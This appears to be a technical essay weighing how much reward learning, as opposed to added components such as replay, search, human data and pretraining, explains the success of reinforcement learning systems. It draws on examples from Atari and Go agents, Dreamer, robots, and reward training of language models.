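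A single number cannot represent a strict order of priorities, such as one in which no gain in speed makes up for even a small loss of safety. This kind of goal violates the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for such goals. An animal with strict priorities would be evidence against a single reward, but an observer would need to show that it refuses to take even a tiny risk for an enormous gain, because ordinary caution fits a reward with a large penalty for injury.

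### How agents represent goals

A reward explanation also needs an account of the agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note that reinforcement learning has a general model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but not of the agent; Q-learning, for example, describes only one possible agent. They think the field could become a complete science of intelligent agents if researchers paid as much attention to the agent as to the environment.

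They also criticise treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop. An animal in a changing world may never reach that point, so it makes more sense to ask whether its behaviour keeps improving than whether it is optimal. The third dogma is the reward hypothesis itself, which they would keep but handle with more care. They doubt, for example, that everybody can rank a walk on the beach against breakfast, or happiness against justice, as completeness requires. In an experiment, a person who cannot rank two things may look like one who is indifferent, because both hesitate and then pick something. Making the breakfast slightly better might separate them, because the indifferent person should now choose it, while the other may still be undecided.

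The choice of states raises a similar problem. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that an agent's goal determines which situations it treats as alike. Somebody who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as equivalent. If she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. A researcher who recorded only her distance from the park would conclude that she walks inefficiently. Letting goals shape the states may describe her better, but a researcher who can change both the states and the reward after seeing the behaviour can also fit more kinds of behaviour.

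Abel and Ho compare a reward to the wording of a sentence, and the preferences among policies that the reward produces to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different rewards can express the same goal, just as two sentences can describe the same event in different words. Rewards express the same goal if they rank all policies in the same order, and an observer who knows only the agent's preferences cannot tell which of them it has. The choice between them can still affect how easily the agent plans or learns. Abel and Ho's example is someone who wants to eat out less. Cooking at home more is almost the same goal, but it is easier to plan, because the person can start with a single dish instead of a long list of restaurants to avoid.

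In 2025, Guy Davidson and colleagues proposed representing goals as programs that produce rewards. A researcher can compare the length of such a program with the length of a plain list of what the agent did.

### A test for reward explanations

That comparison suggests a test of whether a reward explanation is informative: the reward and the learner together should be simpler than the behaviour, and they should predict what the agent will do in new conditions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives similar reasons for looking for a reward, noting that a reward describes an agent's preferences succinctly and remains useful when the problem changes somewhat.

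Suppose a rat runs through mazes with 20 junctions each, choosing between two paths at every junction. Listing its choices takes 20 bits per maze. Another way to describe its behaviour is to specify a reward for reaching food in one of 64 chambers, a small penalty for each step, and a method for finding short routes. Naming the chamber takes 6 bits for each maze. If describing the method and the penalty takes 400 bits, the reward explanation takes 406 bits for one maze, compared with 20 for the list. For 50 mazes, it takes $400 + 50 \times 6 = 700$ bits, compared with 1,000 for the list.

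A reward function that rewards the rat for whatever it does can never be shorter than a list of the rat's actions, because it has to contain that list. A reward function that is zero everywhere is as short as possible, but every route maximises it equally, so it can't be used to predict which route the rat will take.

An experimenter can test a reward-based explanation of a rat's path through a maze by closing a passage. If the rat's reward is for making a fixed list of turns, it should now run into a wall. If the reward is for food, the prediction depends on how the rat learns. A rat that plans with a map should take the shortest open detour as soon as it finds the passage closed, while a model-free learner should keep returning to the closed passage until its estimates change. Since the same reward leads to both predictions, "the rat maximises food" is incomplete without an account of how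 the rat learns.

Observing an agent under new conditions also helps to identify its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect knowledge of an agent's best behaviour in one environment is not enough to determine its reward. They prove that if the agent's choices have a certain kind of built-in randomness, an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount rates. The proof assumes that the reward stays the same throughout. If agents set their own objectives, as Gershman has proposed, the observer would also have to predict those objectives.

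Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them. So a rat may have a stable goal even if an observer needs a new reward to explain its behaviour in every maze. The reward explanation still fails in that case, because it doesn't predict what the rat will do in the next maze.

AlphaZero does well on this test. Its reward takes one line to state, and the same learning procedure produced strong play in Go, chess and shogi. The rules and search procedure that Roitblat lists help explain that play along with the reward, and they belong in the description of the learner. Even with them, the description is far shorter than a record of the program's play.

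The squirrel example in "Reward is enough" has not yet been tested in this way. If the squirrel's only reward is being less hungry, it should eventually stop burying nuts in an enclosure where food is always available and buried nuts always disappear. If it kept burying them for years, a defender of the hypothesis could add a reward for burying, but would then have to use that reward to predict something else the squirrel does.

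## How much the added parts contribute in games and robotics

AlphaZero combines a reward with a search procedure, and most working systems also have major parts besides the reward. Loosemore credits the systems' success to these added parts. Engineers can test this by ablation, which means removing one part, retraining the system and measuring how far its score falls. But what the results show depends on what counts as contributing most to a system's success.

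Suppose, as an invented example, that a program consists of reward learning and one added part, a memory, and scores as follows:

| | Without the memory | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Without reward learning | 0 | 5 |
| With reward learning | 10 | 100 |

Removing the memory lowers the program's score from 100 to 10, and removing reward learning lowers it to 5. These drops add up to 185% of the full score, so they can't be shares of one total, though a critic could cite the 90% drop as the memory's share and a defender of reward learning could cite the 95% drop the same way. Separately, the two parts score a total of 15 points. The other 85 appear only when the program has both.

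One can divide the credit by averaging what each part adds when it comes first and when it comes last. Reward learning then gets $(10+95)/2 = 52.5$ points and the memory gets $(5+90)/2 = 47.5$. But this near-even split results from the averaging rule and is little help in understanding how the program works. Ablation can also make parts look useless. If a program scored 90 with either of two parts alone and 100 with both, removing either one would lower the score by only 10 points, and an engineer might conclude that neither mattered.

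### Atari games

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It used Q-learning, with a neural network in place of a table of values. Two added parts kept the learning stable. A replay memory held the last million moves, and the program learned from random samples of them instead of from each move as it happened. A target network dealt with another problem: Q-learning moves its estimates towards a target that depends on those same estimates, so each correction shifts the target too. DQN computed the target with an older copy of the network, $Q^-$, which it refreshed only occasionally, and trained the current network to reduce

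$$\left(R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q^{-}(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\right)^2$$

Mnih and colleagues also trained versions without one or both parts on five of the games. Their scores on three of them were:

| Game | Both parts | No target network | No replay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |

Pressing buttons at random scores about 2 in Breakout, so the version with neither part had learned almost nothing. Loosemore would have expected this. But the designers wrote both parts to work with any game, and neither contains information about how to play one. They would also be useless without reward. If $R$ is always 0, an estimate of 0 for every action fits the formula, and the estimates give the program no basis for choosing one action over another.

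In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) added six improvements to DQN and then removed them one at a time. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is an expert human's score, DQN's median score over 57 games was 79% and Rainbow's was 223%. Rainbow needed only 7 million frames of play to match DQN's final performance.

The two improvements that mattered most were prioritised replay, which revisits moves with large prediction errors more often, and multi-step learning, which adds up several actual rewards before using an estimate. The full program did better than the versions without them in 53 of the 57 games. Another improvement, learning the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average, made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but after that the version without it fell behind.

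How much a component contributes can depend on the other components. Double Q-learning, which uses two sets of estimates to avoid overrating actions, raised DQN's median score from 79% to 117%, but removing it from Rainbow made little difference. Hessel and colleagues suggest that another component was already countering the overrating. Rainbow could not represent returns above 10, and the actual returns were often higher, so its estimates tended to be too low.

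It is also unclear whether Rainbow's improvements support the critics' case. Most of them change how the program learns from reward, by choosing which prediction errors to learn from or how many rewards to add up. The designers used the same settings for every game. How much credit the added parts deserve depends on the definition of reward learning. They achieved nearly everything if the term means only one-step Q-learning, but reward learning deserves most of the credit if it includes any way of learning from reward.

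The results also vary with the task. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) tested prioritised replay, multi-step learning and double Q-learning on simulated bodies. Removing any one of them usually left the final reward about the same, but slowed learning on the more complex tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Rainbow's parts as fixes for different faults, and notes that they interacted differently in later experiments on smaller problems.

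### Details in the code

Sometimes the part that makes the difference is not the one that gave a method its name. Two popular policy-gradient methods, TRPO and its successor PPO, keep the policy from changing too much in a single update. PPO does this by clipping. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let $A$ be how much better the action turned out than predicted. PPO then maximises

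$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

If an action with a probability of 0.5 turned out well, raising its probability to 0.6 improves this quantity, but raising it further does not.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from small adjustments in PPO's code that its published description left out or mentioned only in passing. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), PPO without clipping did as well as the full method, and TRPO with the same adjustments matched PPO.

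Such details can matter a great deal because a small coding mistake may teach the agent something false. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* singles out how the code handles a run that reaches its time limit. Suppose a simulated robot earns a reward of 1 for every step that it stays upright, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If it never falls, its position is always worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Now suppose an experimenter stops the run after 1,000 steps to save time. If the code treats this as a fall, it sets all later value to 0, and the robot learns that its last upright position was worth 1 instead of 100. The mistake then spreads to earlier positions through the prediction errors.

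Engstrom's finding undermines the view that clipping explains PPO's success. It gives weaker support to Loosemore's case, because PPO and TRPO both learn from reward and the adjustments contain no solution to any task. Still, programmers, not the learning agent, found those adjustments through their own long trial and error.

### Search and human examples

Search and human examples contribute more than stability. DeepMind's Go and StarCraft programs provide some of the best evidence of how much each adds.

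AlphaGo learned from human games before it beat Lee Sedol, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee Sedol version by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing human games. For a closer comparison, the team trained the same kind of network on expert human moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play network overtook it in playing strength within a day.

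AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and gives each move a probability $p$ and the position a value $v$, its forecast of the result. Before each move, a search explores many continuations, guided by these numbers, and arrives at better move probabilities, $\pi$. When the game ends with result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the program adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

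plus a small penalty for large weights. The network therefore learns to forecast the result and to choose at a glance the moves that the search found. The next search starts from better guesses and finds still better moves.

The Elo scale measures playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol and 3,144 for the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui. When the network chose moves without any search, and so without looking even one move ahead, its rating was 3,055. On the usual formula, that gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. It was still nearly as strong as the version that beat Fan Hui, a professional.

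This experiment removed the search only after training. The network had spent 40 days copying the search's choices, so its rating of 3,055 already includes much of what the search contributed. The experiment therefore does not show how well a network could have learned Go from wins and losses without a search to copy. The search also depended on the reward, because if every game had ended with $z = 0$, all positions would have looked equally good.

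AlphaZero's designers wrote its search, but the same search works for Go, chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the best earlier chess programs, by contrast, as "highly tuned to their domain". AlphaZero's search still needs the rules of each game to work out what each move leads to, and people supplied those rules. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that the approach would carry over to other problems, since Go has defined rules and a busy street does not.

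A later DeepMind program, MuZero, is a partial answer to him because it learned its own model of each game. The model was trained to predict only rewards, values and MuZero's own choice of moves, and MuZero played as well as AlphaZero in all three board games. Learning replaced a part that people had previously supplied, although they still provided the search and the network in which the model formed.

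AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program DeepMind presented in 2019, first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing against other versions of itself, with a reward for winning. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players, so it was competent without reward learning, unlike DQN or AlphaGo Zero. After reward learning, it was better than 99.8%. A version that never used human games ended up far weaker than the full one. The human games also influenced the reward learning stage, because AlphaStar earned additional reward for following strategies taken from them.

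The difference between the two games probably has to do with search. A StarCraft player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and sees only part of the map, and AlphaStar did not search ahead. A player that acts at random will almost never build a sensible army, so it needs human examples to learn from. In Go, exact rules and search could replace those examples.

### Rewards for progress

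Designers can also help a random learner by rewarding it for progress. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled near its starting point. If it earned 1 point for every metre of progress, it could indefinitely earn about 40 points per lap by riding in a circle 40 metres across.

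The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to avoid this. A designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it is, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and is the same addition that stops an observer from identifying an agent's reward. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal in metres and there is no discounting, riding 40 metres closer adds 40 to the reward, riding 40 metres away subtracts 40, and riding a full circle adds nothing. Any other kind of added reward will change the best policy in some environment.

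Additional rewards of this kind cannot motivate an agent by themselves. Without the reward for arriving, every route has the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. Randløv and Alstrøm's bonus caused trouble because it did motivate the agent riding the bicycle.

That doesn't mean the designer's contribution is small. Suppose she already knows the true value $v_*(s)$ of every state under the best policy and uses it as $\Phi$. The value of an action in the new problem is then

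$$q_*(s,a) - v_*(s)$$

which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The agent no longer has to think about the future at all, because the designer has done it for her machine. If she knows nothing and sets $\Phi$ to 0 everywhere, the agent has to learn everything itself. Both designs leave the goal unchanged. Removing the bonus and measuring the drop in learning speed would show how useful her knowledge was, but usually only for the particular learner and amount of training.

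### Predicting the world

DreamerV3, a more recent DeepMind program, owes much of its success to prediction. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied it with the same settings to more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change with each action. It then trains on sequences of around 15 steps that the world model predicts. A critic network estimates the value of the predicted situations, and an actor network learns which actions lead to the best ones.

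Hafner and colleagues tested which training errors make the internal descriptions useful. One version learned its descriptions only from errors in reconstructing the observations, and another only from errors in predicting rewards and values. Over 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which requires no reward. This supports LeCun's view that agents get most of their knowledge from prediction.

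Reward still matters to the descriptions, however. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) had run a similar test on the previous version of Dreamer. When errors in predicting reward could no longer shape the descriptions, the program did better on 15 games, worse on 22 and about the same on 18. MuZero, which never reconstructs the screen, shows that reward and value can be enough to train a useful model. Dreamer did better than MuZero across the Atari games overall, but MuZero scored five times as much as Dreamer in *Alien*.

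In all these versions of Dreamer, the actor still learned from reward. The formula it maximises shows what would happen otherwise:

$$\frac{R - v}{\max(1, S)}\,\log \pi(a \mid s) + \eta\, H[\pi]$$

$R$ is the imagined return after action $a$, $v$ is the critic's forecast of the return, $S$ is the typical spread of returns, and $H$ measures how random the policy is. The small weight $\eta$, 0.0003, keeps the actor trying different things. If every reward were 0, $R$ and $v$ would also be 0, and only the second term would be left. Dreamer could still learn to predict its world, but it would act at random.

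Dreamer's best-known result is in *Minecraft*, where it was the first program to find diamonds without human recordings or a planned series of lessons. A player has to gather wood, make tools and dig for better materials, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of the same work, that the program earned a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, such as a stick, a stone pickaxe and finally the diamond. The team took these hand-made reward terms from a competition. Each milestone earns a reward only once per game, so the program can't keep repeating an easy one as the bicycle program did.

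After 100 million steps, or about 100 days of play, Dreamer averaged 9.1 milestones per game. The three other reinforcement learning programs in the comparison, none of which had a world model, averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1. Dreamer's lead over the best of them was modest, but it was the only program to find diamonds. All ten Dreamer runs found at least one, although by the end Dreamer was still finding diamonds in only 0.4% of games.

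Dreamer's designers also built in several general techniques that let the same settings work for every task. One of them shrinks large numbers using $\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, so that rewards of 1 and 1,000 become about 0.7 and 6.9. A technique like this is essential on some tasks, but removing it has no effect on others. Engineers usually have to make such adjustments again when they move a program to a very different kind of task, such as from video games to robotics. Dreamer's designers made them once, so each new result depends less on their work, though it still depends on it to some extent.

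### A learning rule found by machine

People have designed these parts by hand, but they might be learned from reward instead. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) tried this with the learning rule. In Q-learning, a person writes the formula for how a reward changes the agent's estimates. Oh's team replaced this formula with a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes the agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how the agent should change. The meta-network started with random settings, so at first the agents learned nothing useful.

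Write $\theta$ for the agent's settings, $\phi$ for the meta-network's, and $L_\phi$ for the quantity that the meta-network tells the agent to reduce. Learning then takes place at two levels:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_\phi(\theta), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + \beta\nabla_\phi J(\theta')$$

The agent took a step under the current rule. The system then estimated how a slightly different rule would have affected the agent's performance, and changed the rule accordingly. Hundreds of agents ran in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same rule.

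A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked in two collections of games not used to discover it. The team then added those collections to the training and tested the resulting rule on further games, including *NetHack*, a long and difficult dungeon game. They report that their rules matched or beat the best human-designed methods on several benchmarks, and that more varied training environments produced better rules. The agents could also make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some of these turned out to predict large rewards, and others predicted how random the agent's own choices would soon be.

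As recently as 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as value functions. The 2025 result is the best evidence so far for the claim by Silver, who worked on both projects, that pursuing reward can produce the mechanisms of intelligence. It also weakens Loosemore's argument, since reward shaped both the behaviour and the added part, a meta-network that would otherwise have stayed at its random starting point.

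It supports only part of the 2021 conjecture, though. People chose the environments, built both networks, and wrote the outer procedure that improved the rule, so a single agent pursuing one reward did not develop the rule on its own. They also decided that an agent should have a policy and some predictions for the rule to act on. The arrangement resembles evolution shaping an animal's ability to learn more than an animal learning. A stronger test would have the outer procedure develop perception, memory and planning as well.

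### Robots

Blind trial and error is hard to do on real robots, so researchers rely heavily on simulators and human help. In 2018, OpenAI trained a simulated hand to turn a block to whatever position the experimenters asked for, and then ran the policy on a real hand. Because no simulator matches a real hand exactly, the team randomly varied friction, weights and other properties during training, so that the policy had to work in all the variations. The real hand typically managed 13 turns in a row before failing when training included this variation, compared with 0 when it didn't, although the reward was the same in both cases. Random variation is a general method, but people chose what to vary and by how much.

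Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley trained real robot arms on tasks such as plugging a memory module into a circuit board. A person gave demonstrations and took over briefly when an arm was going wrong, and the arm received a reward only when it completed the task. After one to two and a half hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time. Robots trained only to imitate people, with a similar amount of human guidance, succeeded about half as often on average. In a test without demonstrations or corrections, reward learning never succeeded.

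These results closely resemble the invented example, except that here the human contribution achieves a fair amount alone. The robots couldn't do the task without human help, but they needed reward to become reliable, so reward contributed even though it failed by itself. Physical Intelligence's coffee-making robot shows the same pattern. The company says that on the hardest tasks, training with reward and corrections more than doubled the work the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures, compared with learning from demonstrations. Because the reward and corrections were used together, these figures do not separate their effects.

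### What stays in place

Hessel and colleagues' ablations could not show how much some of the added parts contributed, because every version of Rainbow kept them. Each version received small grey images in groups of four, so it could detect which way a ball was moving without using memory. Each also repeated every action four times and counted any reward above 1 as 1, so a target worth 10 points counted the same as a target worth 1. The researchers kept these changes to make the comparison with earlier programs fair.

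Tuning also affects the results, because Hessel's team chose the program's settings with all the parts in place. A version that lacks one part might do better with a different learning rate, in which case some of its lower score comes from poor settings rather than the missing part. Tuning every combination separately would remove the problem, but six parts have 64 combinations, and a single run on one game took about ten days.

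The most important contributions are often the hardest to remove, because an agent must have some inputs, actions and reward. An experimenter can replace these but cannot take them out. The *Minecraft* experiment shows how much depends on them. In the ordinary game, players break a block by holding down a button, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A random policy with a 95% chance of keeping the button down at each step will hold it for 200 steps about once in 29,000 attempts. Hafner's team considered this infeasible to learn, so they made blocks break faster. They also gave Dreamer single commands for crafting tools and a list of everything it was carrying.

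An earlier OpenAI program, VPT, found diamonds using the keyboard and mouse. It learned from recordings of people playing before it received any reward, and its training took 720 graphics processors nine days. Dreamer needed one processor for nine days and no recordings. Dreamer's learning method may well be more efficient, but Dreamer also had easier controls, and this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to them. Finding out would require training both programs with the same controls.

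## What reward training adds to language models

Like VPT's designers, developers of language models begin with human data and add reward later, but on a much larger scale. They first train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. They then give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions with known results or programming tasks with tests, and reward it for getting them right. Researchers call this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

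Scores rise sharply during this stage, but researchers disagree about why. Reward may teach the model new abilities, or it may only make the model do more often what it could already do occasionally. In the second case, most of the credit belongs to pretraining, one of the added parts, as Loosemore would expect. Evidence of new abilities would give some support to Silver and colleagues' conjecture, although a language model, unlike AlphaGo Zero, does not start from nothing.

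### Reward without worked examples

In the best-known experiment, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base language model with reward alone, without first showing it any worked solutions (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in separately marked sections. Neither reward depended on how the model reasoned. The team called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

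The training method, GRPO, is a relative of PPO that compares attempts at the same question. The model answers each question 16 times, and the method gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely.

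If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will succeed at least once in about 28% of groups of 16. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, only about one group in 60,000 will contain a success. The method therefore depends on a base model that already gets some answers right. That dependence is hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark to Patel that a model trained to predict text has no knowledge for an agent to start from.

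DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. During training, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It reached 86.7% when the team took the most common answer from several attempts. As training went on, the model also wrote much longer attempts and began to check its work and try other approaches. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the team reports that words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both length and scores jumped, so the team's decision may explain some of the late change.

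R1-Zero's reward training included no worked solutions, but its base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The DeepSeek team writes that this pretraining enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones and improve them.

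The model's training text might also have included the test answers. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but concedes that this method misses paraphrases. However, memorised answers cannot explain every result, because R1-Zero scored 88.1% on problems from China's 2024 national olympiad, which DeepSeek says are newer than the base model's training text.

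The company then trained DeepSeek-R1 with several things that R1-Zero did without: examples of readable reasoning, a large set of other demonstrations, and rewards from networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety. The examples of readable reasoning lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, but further reward training raised it again, and the finished model scored 79.8%, hardly better than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers ordinary requests, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. The additions therefore mainly improved qualities that a simple check of the answer does not measure.

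### Many tries at one problem

R1-Zero's average score does not show whether it learned to solve new problems. If the base model solved each of the 30 questions on AIME 2024 about one time in six, training could have raised the score to 77.9% just by making the model solve the same questions more often. But if the base model always solved five questions and never solved the other 25, R1-Zero must have learned to solve at least 19 of those 25.

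Researchers try to tell these cases apart by giving a model many attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 2% of the time has a probability of $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, of being right at least once in 100 independent tries. If reward training then raises its success on a single try to 50%, the model is far more useful, but it has not necessarily gained a new ability.

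Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers collect $n$ attempts, count the $c$ that are right, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ of them would include a right one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one of five attempts is right, four of the ten possible pairs of attempts include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.4.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reward training in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

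| Training | Right on one try | Right at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on one try almost tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all went down. To see how both can happen, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. It scores 10% on average with one try per problem, and with 256 tries it will almost certainly solve all ten. After training, it solves each of eight problems half the time and never solves the other two. Its average score on one try rises to 40%, but it can't score above 80% with any number of tries.

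In two comparisons, reward-trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and its reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

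Some correct answers in these comparisons could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per question would answer about 64% of the questions correctly at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions that the base model had answered correctly. Of seven such AIME questions, five had at least one sound solution, one had none and one was unclear. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is less of a problem because a random program will almost never pass a set of tests.

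Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training does not create new ways of reasoning and that the base model sets the limit, but their results do not support all of this equally well. Of the six reward-learning methods they compared, three left the model very slightly ahead of the base model at 256 tries on the same 821 problems, and all six did on an easier test. These differences are too small to show that reward widened the range of solvable problems, but they do mean that training does not always narrow it. The evidence is stronger that training greatly raised accuracy on a single try while barely changing that range.

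Their training was also short, at 450 steps. It used about 460,000 attempts by a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's run used 5.3 million attempts by a model with 671 billion. Yue's team found that training with 32 attempts at each question instead of 8 slightly improved the model's results at high $k$, but it still fell behind the base model. They leave open whether much more training would let it overtake the base model.

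Yue and colleagues also tested a small model that had learned by copying written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a technique known as distillation. It solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many tries each was allowed. The small network therefore had room for abilities that its own reward training had not brought out, so its size doesn't seem to be the limit. DeepSeek had trained R1 partly with reward, which may have created those abilities, but R1's base model may already have had them.

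### Random and wrong rewards

If reward teaches a model which answers are right, a meaningless reward should teach it nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Alibaba's model specialised in mathematics. Some copies received a reward for correct answers. For others, a simulated coin toss decided the reward, or the team rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution. A further group earned a reward for putting any answer in a box. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, the untrained model got 49.4%, and the copies improved as follows:

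| Reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards barely changed the performance of Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, or made it worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers.

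Shao's team found that part of the explanation was the Qwen model's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, which it could not run. It did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the meaningless rewards, the model wrote code in about 90% of its answers or more.

Writing code more often explains only roughly 8 to 12 of the 21 points gained. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would have given a score of $0.9 \times 60.9 + 0.1 \times 28.0$, or 57.6%, and using it in all of them would have given 60.9%. The model trained on coin tosses reached 70.8%, so something else must have made the answers themselves more accurate.

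The consistent effect of coin-toss rewards is also odd, because they push each token's probability up as often as down. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the rule GRPO shares with PPO. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12. Beyond that point a reward can no longer push it up, but a penalty can still push it down. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.08. The rule therefore slightly favours whatever the model already does most of the time, which happened to be useful for this model.

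Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes two rival explanations. The first is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that meaningless rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers. The second is that strong models in general benefit from such rewards, on the grounds that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and some models from other families also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards combined with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are. The review regards the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models.

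Some of the gain may come from an unfairly low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that studies of reward training often measure the untrained model under poor conditions, and that a trained model should at least beat the same base model with a few worked examples in its prompt. *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the experiment by the chip company Graphcore, subtracts about 15 points from each gain for this reason. That leaves a gain of roughly 5 points when rewards are given by coin toss and 15 when they are given for correct answers.

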